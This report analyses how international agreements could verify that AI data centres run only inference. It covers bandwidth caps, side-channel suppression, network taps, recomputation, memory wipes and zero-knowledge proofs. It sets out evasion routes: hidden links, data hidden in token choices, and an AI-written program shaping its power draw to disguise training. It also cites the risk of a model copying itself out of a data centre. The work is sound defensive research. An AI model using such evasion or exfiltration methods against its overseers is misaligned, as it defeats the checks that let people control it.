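For an agreement in the next year or two, separate devices seem the best choice. They work with existing accelerators, and a flaw in one side's device doesn't automatically defeat the other's. But they depend more on the seals, cameras and visits than chip-based limits would, because someone could bypass a device without breaking it by running a cable around it.

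### What the verifier learns

Checking a cap requires much less information than most other ways of checking what chips do. The verifier learns how many bytes enter and leave each pod, and when, but doesn't see the model's parameters, its code or users' messages.

Traffic volumes can still be sensitive, because they would show when a service was busy and how quickly it was growing. A 6 TB transfer into a pod would suggest a new model with about six trillion parameters at one byte each. To hide these details, the limiter could report only whether traffic stayed under the cap, or the operator could send meaningless data to keep the volume constant, though that data would use up bandwidth in a tightly capped pod.

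The same lack of detail limits what a verifier can conclude. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that a cap can't distinguish inference on one model from inference on another. It also doesn't detect training inside a single pod, or rollouts that leave as ordinary text.

The inspections may threaten an operator's secrets more than the cap does. Inspectors would see how the company arranges its machines, and cameras might record screens or labels. X-raying or dismantling parts could expose chip designs. Britain faced a similar problem in arms control. In 1988 and 1990 it ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to test whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, suggests similar trials in British data centres. The two sides could use such trials to agree on camera angles and covers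 for sensitive equipment before anyone signed a treaty.

Operators also have reason to fear sabotage. All of a pod's traffic passes through the limiter, so a verifier who could change its settings remotely could shut down the service during a dispute. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification device that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use for enforcement. A limiter whose setting only an on-site technician could change would be safer still.

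Someone also has to decide whether a broken limiter should let all traffic through or block it. Letting traffic through gives the operator a motive to break the limiter, so blocking is the safer rule for a treaty. But because a fault in the verifier's equipment would then cut off paying customers, operators would probably insist on a sealed spare beside each limiter.

### Hidden links and side channels

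The verifier's main concern is a connection that bypasses the limiter. An undeclared optical fibre would be the worst case because it could carry gradients at full speed. Small wireless transmitters could also bypass the limiter, as could side channels, which carry information through something not meant for communication, such as radio noise from memory chips, vibrations in metal, power cables or cooling water. Published demonstrations collected by MIRI reached up to about 2.2 MB/s under favourable laboratory conditions, which is 17 times Scher and Thiergart's example cap.

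MIRI's defence relies on a basic result of information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. In bits per second, the most that a channel can carry is:

Maximum rate = B × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

B is the width of the frequency range in hertz. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, or raise the noise with a jammer. Sensors force a violator to transmit at low power, and inspectors look for the transmitter. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to 125 bytes per second, the verifier has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

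Some existing high-security enclosures weaken radio signals ten-billion-fold. Matching that would be complicated for a rack of accelerators, which needs openings for air, water, power and fibre. MIRI therefore proposes a cheaper enclosure with bends in its openings, plus jamming to compensate for leaks. Electricians would fit filters to the power cables, and air gaps and flexible mounts would stop vibrations from travelling between racks.

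The study's goal is to reduce all hidden traffic to roughly 1 KB/s or less. At 625 bytes per second, sending a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take more than three years. The equipment would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. This excludes guards and any hardware that inspectors destroy. The figures come from three weeks of research into published work. The study recommends that the parties to an agreement build and attack a prototype before relying on the design.

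MIRI set that goal for network taps, which have to intercept almost all communication. A bandwidth cap can tolerate more leakage because the pod already has a permitted link. A hidden 1 KB/s would add less than 1 per cent to the pod's traffic under a cap of 125 KB/s, and a hidden 1 MB/s would add only 10 per cent under a cap of 10 MB/s. A verifier could therefore do without the most expensive filters under a loose cap, but would need most of the defences under a strict one.

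The boundaries would also have to match the pods. MIRI draws its main perimeter around eight racks, with metal sheets and other barriers between the racks inside. If each rack is a separate pod, those inner barriers matter as much as the main perimeter, and smaller perimeters cost more, according to the study. But an inference pod that does all its work internally needs only a handful of optical connections to the outside, while a pretraining pod needs hundreds. Inspectors would have fewer legitimate cables to examine and would notice an extra one more easily.

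### Feasibility estimates and what exists

| Date | Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Scher and Thiergart | Bandwidth limits in networking equipment | High feasibility, under two years |
| November 2024 | Scher and Thiergart | One design for secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test |
| July 2025 | Baker and colleagues | Monitoring devices and security features in chips | Probably possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress |
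| April 2026 | Cankaya | Network taps | Most viable at the site's edge; at least a year before manufacturing for copper links |
| May 2026 | MIRI | Suppressing side channels | Achievable for under 1 per cent of the cluster's cost |
| July 2026 | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Software monitors and limiters | A couple of person-weeks |

The optimistic and pessimistic estimates are mostly about different things. Scher and Thiergart's rating applies to a fairly simple change to the network. They acknowledge that secret communication devices are a danger but expect engineers to solve the problem. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, ask whether a system could withstand a state determined to cheat, and they include monitoring methods far more complicated than a cap. They outline a plausible answer to every problem they identify, but find that many of the technologies still need to be built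 or tested against attacks.

In the summer of 2026, more than a year and a half after Scher and Thiergart made their estimate, the public prototypes were still small. Few people have worked on the problem, so this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. In August 2026, Milton estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide were working full-time on AI verification, and that total spending on the technical work was less than £15 million, roughly the price of five racks. Milton's company would benefit from more funding, but the small number of published prototypes is consistent with these figures.

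Besides the software monitor and the tray-level limiter, Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean, have built prototype network taps. Amodo is also preparing a pilot system in Sheffield to verify inference. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments on a tray of H200 accelerators to prove that an operator has erased everything in memory. It estimates that the process would take 43 minutes for a GB200 tray without its drives and could take more than 24 hours with them.

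Physical security has received less attention than the computing side. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress review by Amodo that rates tap installation, physical security and audits as "not on track". The review concerns systems that use taps and recomputation, but a bandwidth limiter needs the same protection against hidden cables and tampering. With existing equipment, governments could start counting chips, unplugging backend cables and installing cameras. Giving a rival state good reason to trust the limiters would take longer, and skilled testers would have to attack a full-sized installation.

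## Checks that could be added to bandwidth limits

A limiter counts bytes but does not inspect their contents. A pod capped at 10 MB/s can send out 864 GB a day. That could be answers to customers, or it could be 32 training updates for a trillion-parameter model, at 27 GB each with Covenant's compression. It could also be rollouts for reinforcement learning, which need so little bandwidth that no practical cap would stop them. Lucid Computing therefore describes its traffic limits as a first phase, to be followed by a fuller system of network taps and recomputation.

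A network tap is a device on a cable that records the data passing through, or commits to a record of it. Recomputation means rerunning a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the recorded output.

### Recording traffic and rerunning a sample

Cankaya describes how taps and recomputation would work together:

1. A tap on the pod's outside connection computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
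2. The operator stores the data itself, with a list of which request, model and software each stretch of traffic belongs to.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator gives the matching data to a replay facility inside the data centre, which hashes it again to confirm that nobody has changed it.
5. The facility runs the declared model on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output.
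6. The facility tells the verifier only whether the sample passed.

The hashes lock the record before the operator knows which parts the verifier will ask for. An operator who can't produce the data, or whose data doesn't match the hash, fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model, or a machine may have malfunctioned.

A compressed training update would fail this check, because no approved model would produce it from the recorded prompts. Rollouts from a secretly updated model would also fail. Text that an approved model generates to train another model elsewhere would pass, because the pod did what the operator declared.

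Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a gateway that also removes ways to hide data outside the text. An operator could hide a message in packet header fields that are supposed to be unpredictable, so the gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers that neither side controls. To generate them, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing and order could carry data.

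That gateway sits at the edge of the site, so it stops the results of hidden work from leaving but doesn't monitor traffic between pods inside. A site with capped pods would need a tap on each pod's link. Cankaya's later design allows this, because the group of machines behind a tap can be as small as a single pod of a few hundred accelerators.

Cankaya estimates that taps on the links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price. The operator would also have to store the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. A pod running constantly at 10 MB/s would produce 315 TB a year in each direction. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

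### Why a small replay facility can be enough

The same formula gives the chance of catching a false answer and the chance of finding an altered rack. If every rerun in a sample passes, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the share of false answers is below the figure in the table, which comes from Cankaya's calculations.

| Answers rerun | Largest share that could be false |
|---|---|
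| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 accelerators that answers 17 billion requests a day, or 85,000 per accelerator. Suppose the verifier reruns 3,000 answers a day, and each rerun takes a hundred times as much computing as the original because the replay machines have to emulate another company's chips in software. The reruns would take as much computing as 300,000 ordinary requests, which fewer than four accelerators could handle in a day.

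However, 0.1 per cent of 17 billion answers a day is still 17 million, so it matters how many false answers a violation needs. If each false answer could hide 1 KB, hiding one 27 GB update would take 27 million of them. The verifier checks one answer in 5.7 million, so it would probably catch four or five, and the chance of missing them all would be under 1 per cent. A full pretraining run would need thousands of such updates from every pod.

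Reinforcement learning needs far fewer answers. A run of 300 steps with 500 answers per step would produce only 150,000, and the same sample would have less than a 3 per cent chance of including any of them. To catch such a run 95 per cent of the time, the verifier would have to rerun about one answer in 50,000, or 340,000 a day. If each rerun again takes a hundred times as much computation as the original answer, that would occupy 400 accelerators, or 0.2 per cent of the fleet. This is still practical, but the verifier has to base the sample size on the smallest run it wants to catch.

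The operator could also hide the same data in fewer, larger answers, so the verifier should sample by volume of traffic rather than by request. Sampling from the hashes more or less does this automatically if each hash covers a similar amount of data.

False alarms are a harder problem. If one honest rerun in a thousand failed because of a software fault, 3,000 checks a day would produce three failures, and a real violation would look like one more fault. Cankaya argues that the two sides need to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise, the verifier would either excuse cheating or accuse an honest operator.

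### Answers that don't repeat exactly

Rerunning a model doesn't always give the same answer. Computers round the results of their additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Models also pick tokens partly at random, but the operator can record the seed that produced the random numbers.

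If the verifier tolerates these differences, a violator can hide a message in them by choosing between plausible tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical check to limit this. From its results for a 30-billion-parameter model, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that about 0.1 bits per token could still leak, roughly 0.5 per cent of the 17 bits needed to identify a token.

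For a fleet of 200,000 accelerators, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, the leak would total 5 MB/s, enough to steal a 1 TB model in under three days. But a single pod of 72 accelerators would leak only 1.8 KB/s, so it would need almost six months to send one 27 GB update. With a 10 MB/s cap but no check, it would need 46 minutes. Even the imperfect check would therefore greatly strengthen a cap against pretraining.

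This check looks much weaker against reinforcement learning. The figure of 0.5 per cent is based on 17 bits of information per token, but text written by a model probably compresses to one or two bits per token. A pod that generated as many secret rollouts as honest answers could hide between 5 and 10 per cent of the secret rollouts in those answers. Developers can already discard about 15 in 16 rollouts without harming training, so this leak might be enough for them.

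The better solution is to make the answers exactly repeatable. Cankaya writes that the operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact model, how it was divided across the chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of a four-billion-parameter model exactly in software, though the program is slow. DeepSeek has published software that makes its large models' calculations repeatable with little loss of speed, and Thinking Machines Lab puts the loss at about 5 per cent for its own version.

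With exact repetition, the remaining leaks would be tiny. An operator could still fake hardware failures and encode a message in where each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, at normal failure rates, this would leak about 1,000 bits a day from the whole fleet.

None of these checks restricts what enters the pod. Prompts can contain anything, so a violator could disguise an adapter as a long document and send it in. Recomputation would stop the pod from sending out answers that used the adapter, but only the cap on incoming data would slow the adapter's delivery.

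### Who runs the replay machines

The replay facility handles the operator's models and users' messages in readable form. Its machines might leak this confidential data if the verifier supplies them, or approve false records if the operator does.

Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters in a sealed room inside the data centre, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters all receive the same data and must agree before any result leaves. Each cluster can use fast accelerators that its owner doesn't fully trust, controlled by a much simpler computer that the owner does trust. The simple computer gives the accelerators the recorded input but withholds the recorded answer so that they can't copy it.

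The room needs much better protection against leaks than the pods do. A pod that leaks a kilobyte per second can't do much training, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaking from the room to the verifier could matter. A faulty machine could reveal one bit by disagreeing at a chosen moment, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Cankaya thinks the facility could be as small as three racks. At $4 million per rack, the price MIRI assumed in its study of side channels, three racks would cost $12 million, or 0.3 per cent of the price of a 1,000-rack hall.

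The verifier also has to decide whether the replayed program counts as inference. This is easy if the agreement includes a list of approved models and software, because the facility only has to check that the program is on the list. Without such a list, somebody would have to inspect each program and recognise training even when the operator had disguised it.

### Proofs of compartmentalization

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a test that avoids reading the program. A workload is compartmentalized if it divides into separate tasks that each stay within three limits:

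- the amount of data that goes in
- the amount of data that comes out
- the amount of computation between the two

Each output has to depend only on its own input and a fixed starting point, such as an approved model and its software, so a task can't use anything the pod kept from earlier tasks.

Inference naturally meets these conditions. A million-token prompt is only about 2 MB, and a typical call in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected contains about 250 KB of earlier conversation. Even if the pod answers from a stored KV cache, a replay can produce the same answer from the text.

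A large training run doesn't divide up like this. Training on a trillion tokens uses about 2 TB of text, a million times as much as the longest prompt, and the final model depends on all of it. The operator could declare each training step as a separate task to keep the text in each task small. But each step starts from the training state left by the previous one, which is about 16 TB for a trillion-parameter model. Counted as input, that is nearly eight million times the size of the longest prompt. Compression could reduce the difference, but it would have to be extraordinarily effective to remove it.

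In this system, the operator could run the replay on its own machines. The verifier would compare hashes, data sizes and the amount of computing used, without seeing the model or users' text. This would avoid the hardest part of Cankaya's design.

Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to evade them. The argument seems strong for pretraining, which needs so much more bandwidth than inference that the limits don't have to be precise.

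Some forms of fine-tuning might still fit. A rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model takes only 6 MB. Evolution strategies need even less data. At 30 trials per step and 16 bytes per trial, 500 steps produce 240 KB of seeds and scores. A violator could include this entire history in each task and have the pod rebuild the changed model from it. Rebuilding would take a lot of computation, so the third limit might prevent it, but only if that limit were close to the computation ordinary answers need.

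### Measuring the output that replay cannot explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a related design, which allows some answers not to repeat exactly and measures how much data the differences could hide. All of a pod's traffic passes through an "interlock", a verifier-owned device that records hashes of the encrypted data. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the operator must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

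Information theory provides a way to score this. If the replay gives the recorded token a probability of p, the token contains this much unexplained information:

Unexplained bits = −log₂(p)

A token with a probability of 99 per cent counts as about 0.015 bits, one with 50 per cent as 1 bit, and one with 0.1 per cent as about 10 bits. A thousand tokens at 99 per cent could therefore hide less than two bytes on average. If the pod had sent part of a training update disguised as text, the replay would assign the tokens low probabilities and the score would be high.

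The method in effect adds a second, much tighter cap to the outgoing link that applies only to unexplained data. A pod generating 144,000 tokens per second could hide 1.8 KB per second at 0.1 unexplained bits per token, or 180 bytes per second at 0.01 bits. The verifier wouldn't have to treat every mismatch as a possible violation, which should reduce false alarms.

The paper describes three ways to protect the operator's secrets during recomputation. The operator's machines could do the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier's machines could do it inside an enclosure that the operator controls, or the operator could supply zero-knowledge proofs. The paper also discusses possible attacks and outlines a plan for a prototype.

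### Wiping the memory

Memory wipes would prevent a pod from building up a new model over time. The operator would periodically erase everything, prove that it had done so, and reload an approved model through the fast path. Individual updates can be small, but after thousands of them nearly every parameter has changed, so a violator would have to send the whole changed model back in after each wipe. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, that would take 28 hours at 10 MB/s. Daily wipes would therefore seriously obstruct low-communication pretraining at that size.

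The operator proves that the memory is empty by filling it with data that the verifier can check. The verifier sends a short seed, and the pod computes a long series of random-looking numbers from it until no space is left. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations, with a very short time limit. A pod that had kept a hidden model would lack some of the numbers and have to recompute them within the time limit.

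Amodo makes recomputing too slow by deriving each number from several earlier ones. In its tests, the processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes within the assumed time limit of one millisecond, so Amodo used only numbers that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recover. The pod has to fill all its memory at once, because otherwise it could move a hidden model around in memory during the test.

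Wiping 130 GiB of memory by filling it at first required about 2,000 times as many numbers as the memory could hold, and would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small sections reduced the work, and Amodo estimated that wiping a GB200 tray would take 43 minutes, not counting its drives. At that speed, a pod would be out of service 3 per cent of the time if wiped daily, and 12 per cent if wiped every six hours. Each wipe would also erase the pod's KV caches.

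Amodo estimated that filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours, based on a single 1 TB drive that took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Writing to several drives in parallel might be much faster. Discussions of this work sometimes mention a first test that took about 24 hours and left more than 100 TB of a rack unwiped, but neither figure was measured on a rack.

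The 100 TB seems to be an estimate of the spare flash memory in a whole rack's drives. A drive keeps some capacity in reserve and hides it from the rest of the machine, but an operator who reprogrammed the drive might be able to use it. Amodo expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped if the machine runs a minimal operating system, but that figure presumably excludes this hidden capacity. Amodo ran experiments on the tray of H200s, the single drive and a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer. On the Raspberry Pi, it wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of ordinary memory.

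If the larger estimate is right, the reserve could hold several copies of the training state of a trillion-parameter model. The simplest remedy is to keep drives out of the pods and store approved models elsewhere, which would also avoid the 24-hour wait.

### Accounting for computation and memory

Recomputation checks what leaves a pod, but the pod may have time left over for hidden work. Another check could show that declared inference uses nearly all of the pod's capacity. The verifier would rerun a sample of requests, measure how much computing or memory they need, and scale that up to the total the operator has declared. Any capacity beyond that would be unexplained. The operator could also keep unused memory filled with the verifier's random numbers while the pod serves customers, leaving no room for a second model.

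Arithmetic is difficult to account for because memory speed is the main limit on generating text, so a pod can be fully occupied serving customers while using less than half of its arithmetic capacity. The operator could use the spare capacity for useless calculations, but these might slow down the real work. Accounting for memory avoids this problem, although the verifier would have to allow for the constant growth and deletion of KV caches.

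An operator could also exaggerate the work it had done. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- claiming to have run the same task more often than it did
- declaring a program with useless calculations and then skipping them
- declaring inference whose answers it can predict more cheaply than by running the model

They consider the second the most challenging.

Measuring electricity might provide an independent check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation could be consistent with a record of a machine's power use, but calls it an open question how well such measurements can restrict an operator who tries to manipulate them. A training program written by Claude Fable gives reason for doubt. It varied the size of its calculations so that a chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man, and it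 still trained the network correctly. A violator could use the same method to make training look like inference, though hiding the total energy used would be harder.

Accounting for 95 per cent of a pod's computing would leave 5 per cent for hidden work, so hidden training inside the pods would be slowed about 20-fold. That would be a reasonable target if 5 per cent of all chips were undeclared, but if only 0.1 per cent were, the unexplained capacity in the pods would be a much bigger problem than the secret sites.

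### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model or the text. The verifier can check the proof on its own computer, so neither side needs a replay facility with access to the other's secrets.

The usual objection is that the proofs take too much computation. In tests with very small models, proving that a model had produced one token took more than a million times as long as producing it. The overhead is lower for larger systems. According to Cankaya, a program called zkLLM proved a pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds on one A100. The pass itself should take that chip about a third of a second, so the proof takes a few thousand times as long. One reason for the difference is that zkLLM uses whole numbers, and calculations with them are easier to prove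 than calculations with the rounded decimals that accelerators normally use.

Proving only a random sample of tokens would make even the millionfold figure more manageable. An operator that set aside 0.1 per cent of its computing could prove one token in a billion. If the verifier chose the tokens at random after the pod had sent them, a violator could expect to send about a billion false tokens, or only 2 GB at two bytes each, before being caught.

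One objection is that a token depends on everything before it, so proving one token after 10,000 others might take 10,000 times as much work. The operator could avoid this by publishing hashes of the KV cache as it grew and proving only the latest step. But each false step could then introduce false keys and values as well as a false token. For a large recent model, these might take up about 30 KB per step, which would raise the amount of data that could be hidden from 2 GB to 30 TB.

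Even 30 TB is small compared with what pretraining needs. The 20-pod run of a trillion-parameter model would send about 6,300 TB of updates, some 200 times as much, so the optimists seem to be right about pretraining. For reinforcement learning, however, one token in a billion is too small a sample. The 150,000 answers in the earlier example would total 1.5 billion tokens if each had 10,000. A violator who sent out only the best sixteenth of the answers would have about a 9 per cent chance of getting caught.

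Cankaya's estimates for zkLLM are more encouraging. In the 200,000-accelerator example, 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers were false. Proving one answer in 50,000, the rate that would catch the small reinforcement learning run, would take about 3,100 accelerators, or 1.6 per cent of the fleet. This would use much more compute than ordinary recomputation, but might be worthwhile if it avoided the need for the replay facility.

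Those figures don't include the extra computation needed to imitate an accelerator's rounding. If the proof covered a whole-number version of the model instead, that version's output would sometimes differ from the real model's. Tests on several small models suggest that these differences could leave room for about 0.3 bits of hidden data per token, three times the leak that Cankaya and colleagues calculated for statistical replay. Mistakes in the proof software are another danger, since some earlier systems let people prove false statements.

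*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues, against the common view, that zero-knowledge proofs are practical at the frontier, and aims to verify training with an overhead below 10 per cent. The method would be most useful at the supervised training sites, where the verifier needs to know how much training took place. It would be less useful for inference pods, which need a proof that no training took place.

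### How close the prototypes are

Researchers have proposed a threshold for each of three checks. Meeting any one threshold would probably make training impractical with current methods, even if the violator relied mostly on reinforcement learning.

| Check | Proposed threshold | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computation or memory | More than 95% explained | No robust demonstration |
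| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes for a GB200 tray without drives |
| Recomputation | Less than 0.01% of output available for hidden data | About 0.5% with statistical checks, or exact replay of a small model |

These thresholds assume a cap of about 100 KB/s, which is too low for a modern rack. At that speed, a violator could send only 30 MB into a pod in the five minutes between wipes. At 10 MB/s, it could send 3 GB, enough for a fairly large adapter. Frequent wipes would therefore be much less effective with a cap that let the rack work normally. They are also further from practical use than the other checks, because each wipe takes many times longer than the interval between wipes.

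The threshold for recomputation leaves more room for error. A leak of 0.01 per cent is about 0.0017 bits per token. If rollouts compress to one bit per token, a pod that generated equal amounts of honest and secret text could send out about one rollout in 600. That fraction doesn't depend on the cap, and it is far below the one in 16 at which reinforcement learning begins to degrade.

Statistical replay would have to become about 50 times more accurate to meet that threshold, but exact replay could meet it in one step. The software for repeatable inference already exists, so exact replay seems the most promising check to develop first. Engineers still have to show that it works on a full rack serving a very large model, with constantly changing batches and an operator who is trying to cheat.

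## What rules would be needed and what they would cost

A rule would have to set the network limit that the limiter enforces. It would also have to specify which sites may train large models, who approves each training run, and how large a cluster anyone may own without supervision.

### What the rules would have to specify

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI. Developers may freely carry out training runs of up to 10^22 operations in total. For larger runs, they must first submit their code, data and plans, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The draft bans runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3's training took in 2024. It also bans further training above 10^23 operations on models that already exist when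 the treaty takes effect. Its definition of training includes reinforcement learning and any other method that searches for better parameters, which would cover evolution strategies.

A bandwidth cap alone could not enforce these thresholds. At the training speed Lucid Computing assumes, one GB200 rack would reach 10^22 operations in under ten hours, 10^23 in four days and 10^24 in 40 days, without sending anything to another rack. Regulators who chose thresholds this low would also have to check what each pod computes. A cap suits higher thresholds better, since 10^26 operations would take the same rack 11 years.

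The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. They have enough memory to run DeepSeek-R1, but would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. Twenty such clusters training together could do so in about five weeks if they lost little time to communication. Covenant-72B suggests this is realistic. Its participants each supplied at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so the smallest were barely over the limit.

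The draft's definition of a cluster partly addresses this. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 3.1 GB/s, or if they work on a task together. The bandwidth test would not catch a run like Covenant's, because 3.1 GB/s is 25 times Lucid's cap. The shared-task test would, but only if somebody noticed that the clusters were cooperating. A lower limit on cluster size would help, though according to the draft even clusters of 100 chips would be difficult to find.

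Ordinary computers are a more distant problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that no government could secretly use the 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers that a dangerous project would need. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to double, the options considered under Plan A would be tradable production quotas or consumer chips redesigned so that they could not train AI.

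The draft sets neither a size nor a cap for pods and leaves both to a new technical body. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would set a default cap between 125 KB/s and 1.25 MB/s, and let operators negotiate a higher one if they can show that their services need it. Many such exceptions could weaken the limits, and a published formula would leave less to negotiate. Lucid Computing warns against basing caps on the speeds that data centres normally install, because raising its own cap from 125 MB/s to 1.25 GB/s would divide every estimated slowdown by ten.

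The cap would also need frequent revision, as chips get faster and low-communication training improves. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a review conference every three years. The draft estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, or 27-fold between conferences. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could therefore change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the research restrictions immediately, for 30 days. This power does not cover bandwidth limits, so a tighter cap would need to go through the ordinary process, in which either government has a veto. Agreeing on a schedule of reductions in advance would be safer, because a deadlock would then not leave an outdated cap in force.

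### MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A

MIRI's draft would stop the development of more capable general models, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let development continue more slowly under a deal between the United States and China.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New models | None above 10^24 operations, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | Existing companies keep training, below a capability ceiling that both governments raise together |
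| Inference | Existing models keep running, at monitored sites if the cluster exceeds 16 H100s | Existing and new models run at audited sites, and people everywhere can use them |
| Network limits | One of several restrictions that the technical body may impose | Operators remove the backend network from inference data centres |
| Disputes | The United States and China decide by consensus | The governments bargain case by case |

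Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would monitor declared sites continuously. The technical body could limit the bandwidth between chips, or between chips and the rest of the data centre, to separate inference from training. It could also limit the chips' computing speed or the precision of their arithmetic. If it could not verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

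The draft's thresholds would make the network rules simple. A single modern rack can perform the largest run that the draft normally allows, so hardly any AI data centre would need a backend network. Inspectors could treat almost any backend cable as a violation unless the site has an exception.

Plan A would need fast networks for longer. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train and host their models in monitored data centres. They would speed up AI development in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the most brilliant people. Network limits could keep training out of the inference sites, but the verifier would have to judge what each run at the licensed training sites was likely to produce.

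Plan A also relies on low bandwidth to make it take decades for a model to copy itself out of a data centre. Under a 10 MB/s cap, a six-trillion-parameter model could copy itself out in a week. To stretch this to 20 years, the site would have to keep unauthorised outgoing data below about 10 KB/s across all its pods combined, which would require very accurate checks on what the pods send.

The two plans also differ in how long the rules are meant to last. MIRI would keep its restrictions until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems, and perhaps until governments had dealt with risks such as mass unemployment. Plan A's designers doubt that an agreement can survive that long. Astral Codex Ten points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. It also reports the designers' estimate that a project on the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need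 somewhat more than a decade to become decisive.

### The American export controls

The United States has already tried to restrict training by limiting the bandwidth between individual chips. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell chips to China if they combined high computing speed with at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, so NVIDIA made the A800, which computed just as fast but had links of 400 GB/s. It later made the H800 by cutting the H100's NVLink bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s.

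In October 2023, the department replaced the bandwidth test with limits on computing speed and on computing speed per unit of chip area, which also covered the A800 and H800. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which has the H100's fast links but only about a seventh of its computing speed. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 outperforms the H100 at some kinds of inference, with 20 per cent more tokens per second at peak, because it has more and faster memory. The limits on computing speed therefore left China with a chip suited to inference, whereas the bandwidth test had left it with chips that were still good for training.

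DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have slower links than the unrestricted H100. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, its engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because the links were too slow for it. DeepSeek's published training time implies that each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 400 trillion for Meta's H100s. The slower links clearly did not prevent a frontier-scale run, but they may have slowed it more than these figures suggest, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at a lower precision, which can be up to twice as fast.

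This is weak evidence against caps on pods, because the export threshold was much higher than those caps. One H800 can send 200 GB/s over NVLink, more than the 131 GB/s that a whole pod of 128 H100s needed for Llama's gradients. Lucid's cap is equivalent to 1.7 MB/s per chip in each direction, about 170,000 times less than the 2022 threshold. The export rule also didn't limit how many chips a buyer could connect, and DeepSeek still had an ordinary backend network between its servers.

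Even a much stricter chip limit would have had the drawback of slowing the links inside a server, which inference needs for large models, as well as the links between servers. A pod cap does not affect the links inside a server. But the manufacturer builds a chip limit into the product, so it needs no inspectors in the data centre, and the buyer cannot remove it by plugging in a cable. The export controls also show how quickly a company will design a product just below a threshold. Pod rules based on the number of chips would invite companies to do the same by using fewer but larger chips.

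### How quickly an operator could undo the limits

The time needed to restore a training network depends on what the operator removed. The estimates below are for a hall of 1,000 GB300 racks, where 100 technicians work ten hours a day. They assume one minute to plug in a loose cable, and ten minutes to install and test one from storage. The last column adds the time for a training run of 10^27 operations, at the speed Lucid assumes for the older GB200 rack.

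| What the operator has to restore | Cables to connect | Time to restore | Time until the run is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limiter's setting, with all cables in place | None | Minutes | 40 days |
| Cables unplugged at the racks | 72,000 | About a day | 41 days |
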